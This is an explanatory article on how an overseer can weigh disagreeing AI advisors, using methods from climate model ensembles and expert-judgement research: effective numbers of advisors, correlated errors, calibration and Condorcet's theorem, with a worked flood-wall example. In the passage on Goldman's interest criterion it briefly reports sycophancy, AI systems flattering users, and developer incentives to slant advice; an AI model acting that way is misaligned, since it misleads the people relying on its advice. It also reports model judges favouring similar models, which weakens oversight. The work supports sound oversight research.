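# Adjudicating between disagreeing AI advisors with methods from climate model ensembles and structured expert judgement

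## The overseer's problem and where the borrowed methods come from

Adjudicating between AI advisors means deciding what to do when several AI systems answer the same question differently. An *advisor* is an AI system that gives a recommendation, an estimate or a probability. The *overseer* is the person or body that must act on the advice but cannot fully check it, such as a minister, a hospital board or a town's engineers. Advisors that all answer the same question form an *ensemble*. Climate scientists use the same word for a set of models, and they have worked for about thirty years with dozens of models that disagree about the same future. Risk analysts face similar disagreement within panels of human experts. Both fields have developed rules for turning differing answers into something a decision-maker can use, and those rules may also help an overseer of AI systems.

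People already consult more than one AI system. Min (2025) reported for Euronews that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, used both ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a "second opinion" on running the country. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a medical example in which one of several diagnostic systems may find nothing concerning in a scan while another flags possible cancer.

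Such conflicts are common even between advisors of similar quality. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On the larger test, pairs of models that each scored above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. Disagreement must shrink as scores approach 100%, since two models that are each right 95% of the time can differ on at most one question in ten, but it can grow again on harder questions. Yang and Wang also had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 from the original human graders. The highest model estimate was nearly twice the lowest, and all eight were below the human figure.

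Advisors can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet there are at least two advisors on each side about 61% of the time. A narrow majority is still less likely to be right than a wide one. With fourteen advisors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

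### Three options and a flood wall

An overseer who holds several answers can combine them, choose one of them, or decline to do either.

Combining means computing a single answer from all the advisors' answers, by a vote, an average, a median or a weighted version of these. Some products do this automatically. According to the technology news site CIOL, the Perplexity search service has a mode called Model Council that sends a question to three models at once. A fourth model reviews the replies, resolves conflicts where it can and writes one answer, marking where the three disagreed. The user then depends on the fourth model's judgement, which is no easier to check than the others'.

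Choosing means acting on one advisor's answer and setting the rest aside, so the overseer needs some reason to think that advisor is more likely to be right. An overseer who declines both courses treats the disagreement as a sign that the question is still open. They then wait, gather more evidence, or look for an action that would have acceptable results whichever advisor is right.

An invented case shows how much the choice of method matters. A coastal town must choose the height of a new flood wall and asks five AI advisors, A to E, which recommend 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.5 metres. A, B and C run on the same base model, a large trained network that developers use to make several products. D runs on a second base model and E on a third. The town cannot test these heights before it builds, because the storm that would test them may be fifty years away.

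| Rule | Working | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Median | middle value of the five | 2.2 m |
| Mean | 14.0 ÷ 5 | 2.8 m |
| Mean, one vote per base model | (2.17 + 3.0 + 4.5) ÷ 3 | 3.2 m |

The advice is the same in every row, but the wall height differs by a metre depending on the rule. Each rule also relies on an assumption. The median ignores how far E is from the rest. One vote per base model treats A, B and C as a single opinion, which may give them too little weight if the three products draw on different tide records. If the town chooses a single advisor instead, the wall could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.5 metres. If it leaves the disagreement unresolved, it might build to 3 metres on foundations that could support 4.5.

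### Climate models and CMIP

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. It divides them into grid cells and steps the equations of fluid motion forward in time. Much of what happens in clouds and turbulence is smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate it with simplified formulas called parameterisations. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, report that such a program has several million lines of code and that various formulas can usually represent a single process. Two competent teams can therefore build models that simulate different amounts of warming under the same emissions.

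The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995 under the World Climate Research Programme, collects results from climate modelling centres. The centres run a common set of experiments, including simulations of the recent past, control runs that show natural variability, and several scenarios of future emissions. They file the output in a standard format in a shared archive. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) counts over 84 models from at least 43 institutions.

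Any centre whose model meets the technical standards may contribute, so nobody designed the collection to cover the range of possible climates. Climate scientists call it an *ensemble of opportunity* because it contains whatever models happen to exist. Jebeile and Crucifix point out that each team tries to make its model as accurate as possible, so the archive fills up with best guesses and largely misses outcomes that are unlikely but plausible. A set of commercial AI advisors comes about in much the same way. Each developer aims for the best product, and nobody selects the advisors so that the spread of their advice matches the uncertainty about flood walls or any other question.

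Unlike a weather forecast, which can be checked within days, a climate projection for the end of the century can't be checked before governments have to act on it. Katzenberger and colleagues explain that modellers therefore compare each model with the past and present climate, assuming that a model which does badly there will also do badly on the future. They describe this assumption as commonly accepted but also as a limitation, because the role of circulation patterns may change over the century. An overseer relies on the same assumption when testing AI advisors on questions with known answers and then trusting the best of them on a question whose answer is unknown.

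### Structured expert judgement

Structured expert judgement is a formal way to get numerical estimates from experts when data are too scarce to provide them. To estimate the yearly chance that a dam fails, for example, an analyst asks a panel of specialists the same precisely worded questions. Each specialist answers separately with a probability or a range, and the analyst records their reasons and combines the answers by a stated rule. This keeps the most confident speaker from dominating and leaves a record that others can audit. In Roger Cooke's version, the analyst also asks *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and weights the experts by how well they answer them. Climate ensembles have more in common with this method than they appear to. Jebeile and Crucifix argue that a climate model can be read as an aggregate of expert judgements, because it results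 from a long history of decisions about what to represent and how, and that an ensemble can be read as a sample of modelling teams' judgement.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably believe one of two experts who contradict each other, while remaining a novice. The novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to check the experts' claims against them. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that the philosopher Rico Hauswald has named the AI version the "subject/2-AI" problem and calls it a near-identical counterpart. Goldman proposes that novices who cannot judge evidence about the subject look for evidence about the experts. He lists five kinds: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or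 bias, and track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot judge whether they are true. The novice can still draw an indirect inference: if one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. With AI advisors, the town can easily ask D why its figure differs from E's, pass the reply to E, and continue for as many rounds as it likes. But the indirect inference is weaker here, because a language model can produce a fluent rebuttal in seconds whether or not its case is sound.

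Goldman is more suspicious of agreement. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and concludes that the followers add no weight to the guru's opinion, however many there are. A second expert's agreement adds weight only if the expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an overseer starts at even odds, and advisor X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second advisor, Y, agrees with X's endorsements 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, Y's agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1. If Y agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 45% of the time when it is false, Y's agreement raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%.

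Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is true in general and holds that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic above holds for anyone who is as likely to agree with X on a falsehood as on a truth. How many real followers fit that description is open to dispute. Goldman does not presume that opinions are independent when the novice has no information either way, because people who work in one field often take their views from a common third party. An overseer can poll twenty AI advisors in a minute, but shared training data may give them a common source of this kind.

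Credentials are also easy to find, because developers publish benchmark scores, which are the nearest thing an AI advisor has to a degree. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) identifies contamination as perhaps the most fundamental weakness of these scores, because the training data may already contain the test questions and their answers. Even an uncontaminated score has limited use in a dispute. Yang and Wang compared pairs of models that had similar scores but still differed on many questions, and an overseer could not tell from the scores which model to follow on any one of them.

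Goldman's evidence on interests is a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI advisor collects no fee, but its developer has interests. Goldhaber warns in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that AI companies would have a strong incentive to push advice subtly against concern about catastrophic risks. Goldhaber also lists sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and confirm what they already believe. A declaration of funding, the usual safeguard with human experts, would reveal neither problem in an AI system's answers. However, the overseer can run a test that few human experts would sit through, asking the same question in fifty fresh sessions, hinting at a low wall in half of them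 and a high wall in the other half, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. He argues that a novice can mark an expert's past answers because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. With human experts the record is often unavailable in practice, as for a juror who hears two expert witnesses and can't look up their histories. Track records are easier to get for AI advisors, because an overseer can put a thousand questions to one in an afternoon and mark all the answers.

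Contamination affects the record as much as it affects benchmarks. If the town tests its advisors on famous storm surges, they may reproduce published figures. Unpublished tide measurements or next month's water levels would make a fairer test. The developer may also replace the advisor with a new version, leaving the town with a record of a system that nobody is using.

### Calibration and scoring rules

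Many advisors answer in probabilities, and marking those takes more than counting right and wrong. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated advisor gives 70%, about seven in ten happen. (Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, uses the word differently, for judging an expert by one's own opinions.) A *scoring rule* turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. A common one, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. For events that happen seven times in ten:

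- an advisor that gives 70% averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21;
- an advisor that gives 90% averages 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

The overconfident advisor scores worse, and no single figure scores better than 70%. Statisticians call such a rule proper, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. An advisor that gives every town on the coast the regional average chance of flooding may be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling which towns are at greater risk. The Brier score penalises this as well as poor calibration, since an advisor that correctly separates the risky towns from the safe ones gets a lower, and therefore better, score. Each advisor gets a separate score, however, so A, B and C could all score well and still be wrong about the same storm.

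## What it means for advisors to err independently

Two advisors err independently if someone who knows the right answer could not predict one advisor's answer any better by learning the other's. Statisticians call this *conditional independence* given the truth. If T is the truth and X and Y are the advisors' answers, this means that P(X and Y | T) = P(X | T) × P(Y | T), where the bar means "given". Annan and Hargreaves (2017) argue in *On the meaning of independence in climate science* that any usable theory of model independence must build on the statistical definition, and that much research in their field ignores it.

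The words "given the truth" matter because good advisors tend to agree even when their errors are independent. Suppose X and Y each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, and "yes" is right for half of the questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A "yes" from Y therefore raises the chance of a "yes" from X from 50% to 68%. The answers are linked only through the truth, since X is wrong 20% of the time whether Y is right or wrong. If both advisors improve to 95% and their errors remain independent, they agree on more than 90% of the questions.

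When advisors err independently, an overseer can multiply the likelihood ratios of their endorsements. If X's endorsement moves even odds to 4 to 1, an endorsement from an equally accurate and independent Y moves them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Advisors from different makers are not necessarily independent. Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *Model Independence Day*, notes that two climate models may have nothing in common in their formulation, history or use and still rest on the same false assumption about the real world. Different answers do not guarantee independence either. If the right height for the town's flood wall is 4 metres, advisor A at 2.1 metres and advisor D at 3.0 metres disagree, but both are too low. Close answers may only mean that both advisors are good, since two advisors that are each within 0.3 metres of the truth can't be more than 0.6 metres apart. Different wording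 is even weaker evidence of independence, because an engineering report full of formulas and a page of plain prose can both depend on the same outdated sea-level figure.

### Comparing two error records

The *phi coefficient* measures how far two advisors err on the same questions beyond what chance would produce. The overseer needs a set of questions with known answers, and marks each advisor 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If X is wrong on a share p of the questions, Y on a share q, and both on a share b, then

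φ = (b − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)).

If two advisors each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, chance would give about 4 shared errors. If they share 10, phi is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.375. Four shared errors would give a phi of 0, and 20 would give 1. Phi can't reach 1 when the two error rates differ. If X gets 10 questions wrong and Y gets 40 wrong, including all 10 that X missed, phi is only 0.41.

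Phi counts all wrong answers alike, so an overseer also needs the rate at which two advisors give the *same* wrong answer when both err. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, illustrate this with a question on which 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. A model that picks the second label and a model that picks the third both count as wrong, but they depart from the human judgements in different directions. In a vote among nine advisors, four correct answers can win if the five wrong ones are spread over three options, but they lose if all five are the same.

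The rate at which two advisors give the same wrong answer when both are wrong also needs a baseline. On a four-option test, two advisors that choose at random among the three wrong options match a third of the time, and more often if one wrong option is tempting. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers are always the same, so the rate is 100% and can't show whether the advisors err independently.

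### Hard questions produce correlation by themselves

Errors can be correlated even when no advisor has influenced another and no two share a flaw, because some questions are harder than others. For repeated answers from a single model, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the correlation as the variance of the success rate across questions divided by p(1 − p), where p is now the average success rate.

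Suppose each advisor answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are of each kind. The success rate averages 65% across questions, with a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between two advisors' results is 0.0625 / 0.2275, or 0.27. Within the easy questions or within the hard ones, the correlation is zero.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate the two causes. Nine language models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average phi over the 36 pairs of models was 0.391. Kohli then sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about each, and shuffled every model's errors within each group. Shuffling preserves the error rates and the pattern of difficulty but breaks any other link between the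 models. The average phi fell to 0.060.

Difficulty therefore seems to explain only a small part of the correlation. But the groups reflect what people find difficult, so an item that is easy for people and hard for every model is grouped with the easy ones. Some of the remaining correlation may come from such items, although an overseer would have good reason to count those as shared errors anyway.

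### The effective number of advisors

The *effective number of advisors* is the number of independent advisors that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. If k estimates each have variance v and the average correlation between pairs is r, their mean has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The mean of n independent estimates would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

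n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For Kohli's panel, k is 9 and r is 0.391, so the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128 and the effective number is 2.18. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, here about 2.6, but never passes it.

| Advisors, at r = 0.391 | Denominator | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.782 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 2.564 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 4.128 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 39.709 | 2.52 |

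Lowering the correlation helps more than adding advisors. Kohli calculates that nine judges with an average correlation of 0.20 would be equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. No number of judges could reach that figure at a correlation of 0.391. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel did better than any single judge in it.

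A second formula, k / λ_max, uses the whole table of correlations instead of their average. The table's *eigenvalues* measure how much of the total variation, k, belongs to each separate pattern of error, and λ_max is the largest of them. The formula gives k if the advisors are independent, because every eigenvalue is then 1, and gives 1 if they are identical, because a single pattern then accounts for all the variation. Kohli found a λ_max of 4.17, which gives 2.16 effective judges, almost the same as the result from Kish's formula. The two formulas give the same result when every pair of advisors has the same correlation.

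The two measures can differ a good deal when the advisors form groups. Suppose the town's advisors A, B and C, which share a base model, have error correlations of 0.8 with each other, while the errors of D and E are independent of everyone else's. The average correlation over the ten pairs is 0.24, and the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2.6, 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The table adds a third measure, the *participation ratio*, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares.

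| Measure | Working | Effective number of five |
|---|---|---|
| Kish | 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.24) | 2.6 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 5 / 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Participation ratio | 25 / 8.84 | 2.8 |

Kish's formula is the right one for an overseer who will take a plain average, because it comes from the variance of that average. The participation ratio describes how many different kinds of error the panel makes, and more kinds do not always mean a better average. Li and colleagues construct a panel of four judges whose participation ratio rises from 2 to 2.29 while the squared error of its average rises by a quarter. A change from two pairs of identical judges to a correlation of 0.5 between every pair would fit these figures. On their real panel of 32 language models, the effective size ranged from about 2.0 to 6.5 depending on the task and on what they were trying to match. An effective size therefore means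 little unless its author states which formula produced it and for what purpose.

Advisors that estimate a quantity can also share an error that doesn't show up in the correlation between their errors. Suppose the advisors recommend walls that are on average 1 metre too low, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Correlation is calculated from how each advisor's errors vary around that advisor's own average error, so the shared metre doesn't affect it. Fortuna and Bertalanič write the expected squared error of an average as b² + σ² / n_eff, where b is the shared bias, σ is the standard deviation and n_eff is the effective number of independent advisors. With a correlation of 0.2, the expected squared error is 1.25 for one advisor and 1.09 for the average of five, and adding more advisors can't bring it below 1.05.

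The same researchers tested language models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know. About 87% of the squared error came from biases shared by a model's repeated answers to the same problem, so averaging those answers could remove little of it. Averaging five answers reduced the mean size of the error, measured in powers of ten, by only about 6%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

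The classic argument for polling many advisors is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a majority vote between two options and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence: each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and the votes are independent given the truth. Under these assumptions, a majority vote among three people is more likely to be right than one voter, a vote among five is more likely still, and the probability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

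The theorem fails quickly when questions differ in difficulty. The middle column below gives the majority's accuracy when Condorcet's assumptions hold, and the last column gives it for the earlier mix of easy and hard questions. In both cases, each advisor is right 65% of the time overall.

| Advisors voting | Independent errors | Half easy (90%), half hard (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
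| 3 | 72% | 66% |
| 9 | 83% | 63% |
| 25 | 94% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

On a hard question, each advisor is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding advisors to a vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove more generally that a vote among repeated answers from one model settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. In their tests on school mathematics problems, a single agent answering directly was right on 34.3% of the questions, and a vote of five on 34.1%. At least one of thirty agents was right on 54.4%, but voting does not show which agents were right.

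The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still do better than its average member when votes are correlated, if the average correlation is low enough. In *Independent opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on circumstances such as whether the voters see the same evidence. If all five of the town's advisors rely on one tide gauge, and the gauge has been sinking, their errors may be independent given the gauge's readings but not given the true sea level. Adding more advisors who rely on the same gauge would not correct its error.

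In their review of jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) describe a tension between assuming that voters are competent and assuming that they err independently. The mix of easy and hard questions illustrates it. If the overseer ignores difficulty, each advisor is competent, at 65%, but their errors are correlated. If the overseer considers only the hard questions, the errors are independent but the advisors are no longer competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) offer a weaker theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Even that pattern fails in the last column of the table, so their result must depend on assumptions about how often a question misleads most voters.

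Kohli simulated the nine language models voting independently, with each model keeping its actual error rate at each level of difficulty. In the simulation, the majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real majority.

### Rival definitions in climate science

Climate scientists have often treated each model's estimate as the truth plus an independent random error that averages out to zero across models. Annan and Hargreaves show that if this were true of 19 models from CMIP3, the third phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would be 3.2 °C, give or take 0.3 °C, with 95% confidence. Adding more models would narrow that range without limit. In practice the models' errors resemble each other, and Schmidt reports that the average stops improving after 10 or 15 models.

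Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped climate models by the temperature and rainfall they simulated. They found strong similarities among models that came from the same institution, shared an atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. They called models "independent" if each contributed additional information. Annan and Hargreaves object that this leaves "information" undefined and doesn't specify how similar two independent models can be. The idea still has some use for someone overseeing AI advisors, because an advisor that uses data from a second tide gauge adds information even if it recommends the same sea wall as another advisor.

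Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a set of 24 was equivalent to. They mapped each model's errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind, and subtracted the error pattern common to all the models. They then calculated the effective number of models in two ways, from the participation ratio and from the spread of correlations. One method gave about 7.5 and the other about 9, with results for single quantities ranging from about 3 to 15. When they left the common error in, the participation ratio gave only 3 to 4. Removing six models with close relatives from the same centre or with shared code raised the effective number by less than 10%, so near-copies were not the main reason it was low.

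Annan and Hargreaves consider even eight effective models too many. Eight independent estimates centred on the truth would all fall on the same side of it only once in 128 times. The ensemble's full range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then contain the real value with 99% confidence, which they think is unrealistic for models with common limitations. With three or four effective models, the chance that all fall on the same side is one in four or one in eight. Much of the problem comes from subtracting the models' common error before counting them, because that error could push the whole ensemble to one side. An overseer should therefore count AI advisors without subtracting the error they share.

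Annan and Hargreaves's own test for dependence does not use the truth. A researcher receives a set of unnamed model outputs and tries to identify the one from a particular model. The researcher then sees the named output of a second model. If this improves the guess, the two models are dependent, given the ensemble. They tried this on 25 simulations that included nine pairs, each from a single institute, and gave higher probabilities to outputs closer to that of the named model in the pair. The right output typically received a probability of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a blind guess.

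An overseer could run such a test on questions whose answers nobody knows. But the result depends on what the researcher knows, and Annan and Hargreaves accept that ignorance implies independence. A town that didn't know A, B and C share a base model might count them as three independent advisors, but that would not make its wall any safer. The test also can't reveal an error that every model in the ensemble shares.

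*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger et al., 2019) reviews attempts to measure dependence between climate models and groups them by what they compare. Some compare ancestry, for example by counting shared components. One such study found that sharing even a single identical component made two models' results measurably closer, but modelling centres publish too little of their code and history to trace every model's full ancestry. Others compare outputs, which risks penalising two models for both being accurate, or for reaching the same result by different mechanisms. Comparing errors avoids the first problem, because an error is a departure from observations.

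Even then, the errors of independent models can be correlated. If reality includes chance variation, such as the timing of warm and cool years, each model's error combines its own chance variation with reality's. Reality's variation is common to all the errors and makes up half of each error's variance, so perfectly independent models would have an error correlation of 0.5. AI advisors' forecasts also share this source of error, since one freak storm can make every forecast of a winter's highest tide wrong.

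Abramowitz and colleagues do not choose a single definition of independence, because the right one depends on the problem. A climate model represents many separate physical processes. Models should agree on the processes that observations constrain well, and there is reason to want independence only where observations leave uncertainty. Two models may therefore be independent for one question but not for another. Katzenberger and colleagues report that no definition had been broadly accepted by 2026, although CMIP now requires centres to describe their models in enough detail to make comparisons of ancestry easier.

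Error correlation comes closest to capturing an overseer's practical worry that the advisors will be wrong together. The overseer can measure it only on questions with known answers, and those questions should resemble the actual decision. Two advisors may err independently on history questions but together on tides, so the town would learn more by testing them on a hundred past water levels than on a thousand quiz questions.

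## Shared code, shared training data and how alike the errors are

### Family trees of climate models

Climate modelling centres often borrow components that have worked well elsewhere, and some newer centres run adapted versions of whole models. Katzenberger and colleagues give two examples of borrowed components. Several centres, including the makers of Britain's HadGEM3, use the same ocean model, NEMO. HadGEM3, three American models, a Canadian one and a Norwegian one all use McICA, a scheme that estimates how radiation passes through a cloudy atmosphere. If McICA misrepresents some type of cloud, all six models can have the same error.

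In 2023 the climate scientists Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the ancestry of 167 models from 38 centres. They focused on the atmosphere code because, as the magazine Eos explains, scientists think the way models represent clouds contributes most to the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide. A 2024 summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reports that the models fall into 14 families. The three largest supplied about 52% of the models in CMIP5 and 70% in its successor, CMIP6. Fourteen may be an overcount, because the researchers counted the two largest families in CMIP6 separately even though they split from a common ancestor in the 1980s.

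Models with shared ancestry do not always produce similar results. Six CMIP6 models descend from one atmospheric model at Britain's Hadley Centre, and their clouds amplify or dampen warming in very similar ways. But in the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, climate sensitivities range widely around the average. The consortium explains that each team tunes a shared component to work well with the rest of its own model, which can substantially change the model's behaviour.

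A family can also shift the ensemble's average. CMIP6 had a higher average climate sensitivity than CMIP5, mainly because of the six Hadley models and a similar number from the largest family. When Kuma and colleagues gave less weight to each model in a large family, the CMIP6 average fell by about 0.25 °C.

Some centres submit several versions of one model. The German MPI-ESM1.2 appears at high and low resolution, and the European EC-Earth3 appears with and without vegetation that responds to the climate. A plain average gives a centre that submits four versions four times the weight of a centre that submits one.

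Models that share no code can still become more alike through tuning. Before releasing a model, developers adjust uncertain parameters, such as those for clouds and convection, to make the simulation fit observations better. Two teams that tune to the same observations can also both pick up the faults in that data. Katzenberger and colleagues add that researchers often evaluate models against the same observations that developers used for tuning, so a good score may show only that the tuning worked. They also warn that standard benchmarks could make models more similar.

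### How often AI models give the same wrong answer

Developers of commercial AI models often do not disclose their size or architecture, so researchers usually look for dependence in the models' answers instead. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using three collections of answers:

- 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face;
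- 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard;
- 20 models rating how well a CV fitted a job description, for 1,800 pairs, of which the researchers rated 450 themselves.

When two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The rate was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

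Random choice is a lenient baseline, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, how often two wrong answers from the *other* models match on the same question. This baseline can reveal that a pair is unusually alike, but it treats mistakes that all models tend to make as normal, and those are the mistakes an overseer most needs to know about.

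Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find out which pairs of models made the most similar errors. On Helm, it predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, the prediction rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7 and a shared architecture adds 8. An overseer who picks the most accurate advisor from each of several companies may therefore still get advisors that make the same mistakes.

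Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A town that hired one advisor built on each would have had almost no way to learn from the product descriptions that their errors were so alike.

The same researchers simulated job markets to see the effects of such correlations. In one simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, employers hired better applicants when they used recent, accurate models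 than when they used a more varied selection, which suggests that accuracy can matter more than diversity.

### A similarity measure, and judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

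CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree on the right answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on a wrong answer 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 3% of the time, for a total of 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

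Unlike the phi coefficient, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and can use the probability each model assigns to every option. A model that splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options then counts as almost identical to one that splits it 49 to 51, although their top answers differ. But CAPA's expected agreement assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option raises CAPA just as it raises the matching rates on Helm.

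Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. They were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so the researchers do not think difficulty explains much of the trend.

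In the same study, nine models judged whether 39 models had answered open-ended questions correctly, without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this was deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

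Kim and colleagues explain how shared errors can produce such favouritism. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, a weaker model got credit for every mistake it shared with that judge, and a stronger model lost credit whenever it was right and the judge was wrong. The same could happen in a service where one AI model reviews the advice of several others. If E's recommendation of a 4.5-metre flood wall were correct, a reviewing model that shared the error of A, B and C might still mark E down.

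### Which causes researchers have measured

AI advisors could share errors for at least four reasons. Their developers may train them on much of the same text, train them on other models' outputs, adjust them to similar human preferences, or optimise them for the same benchmarks. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of sharing a company and the effect of sharing an architecture, but neither result separates these four causes. For example, models from one company may share training text, tuning methods and target benchmarks.

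**Overlapping training text** is the most common explanation for similar errors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* attributes shared blind spots to a shared "training heritage" but does not measure its effect. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which asked four language models about the features of 300 writing systems and collected 12,000 answers. All four overestimated and underestimated much the same features, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.90 to 0.98. Their raw error rates were less alike. Common training text is a plausible cause because the models have different architectures, but the study did not vary the text to see whether the errors would change.

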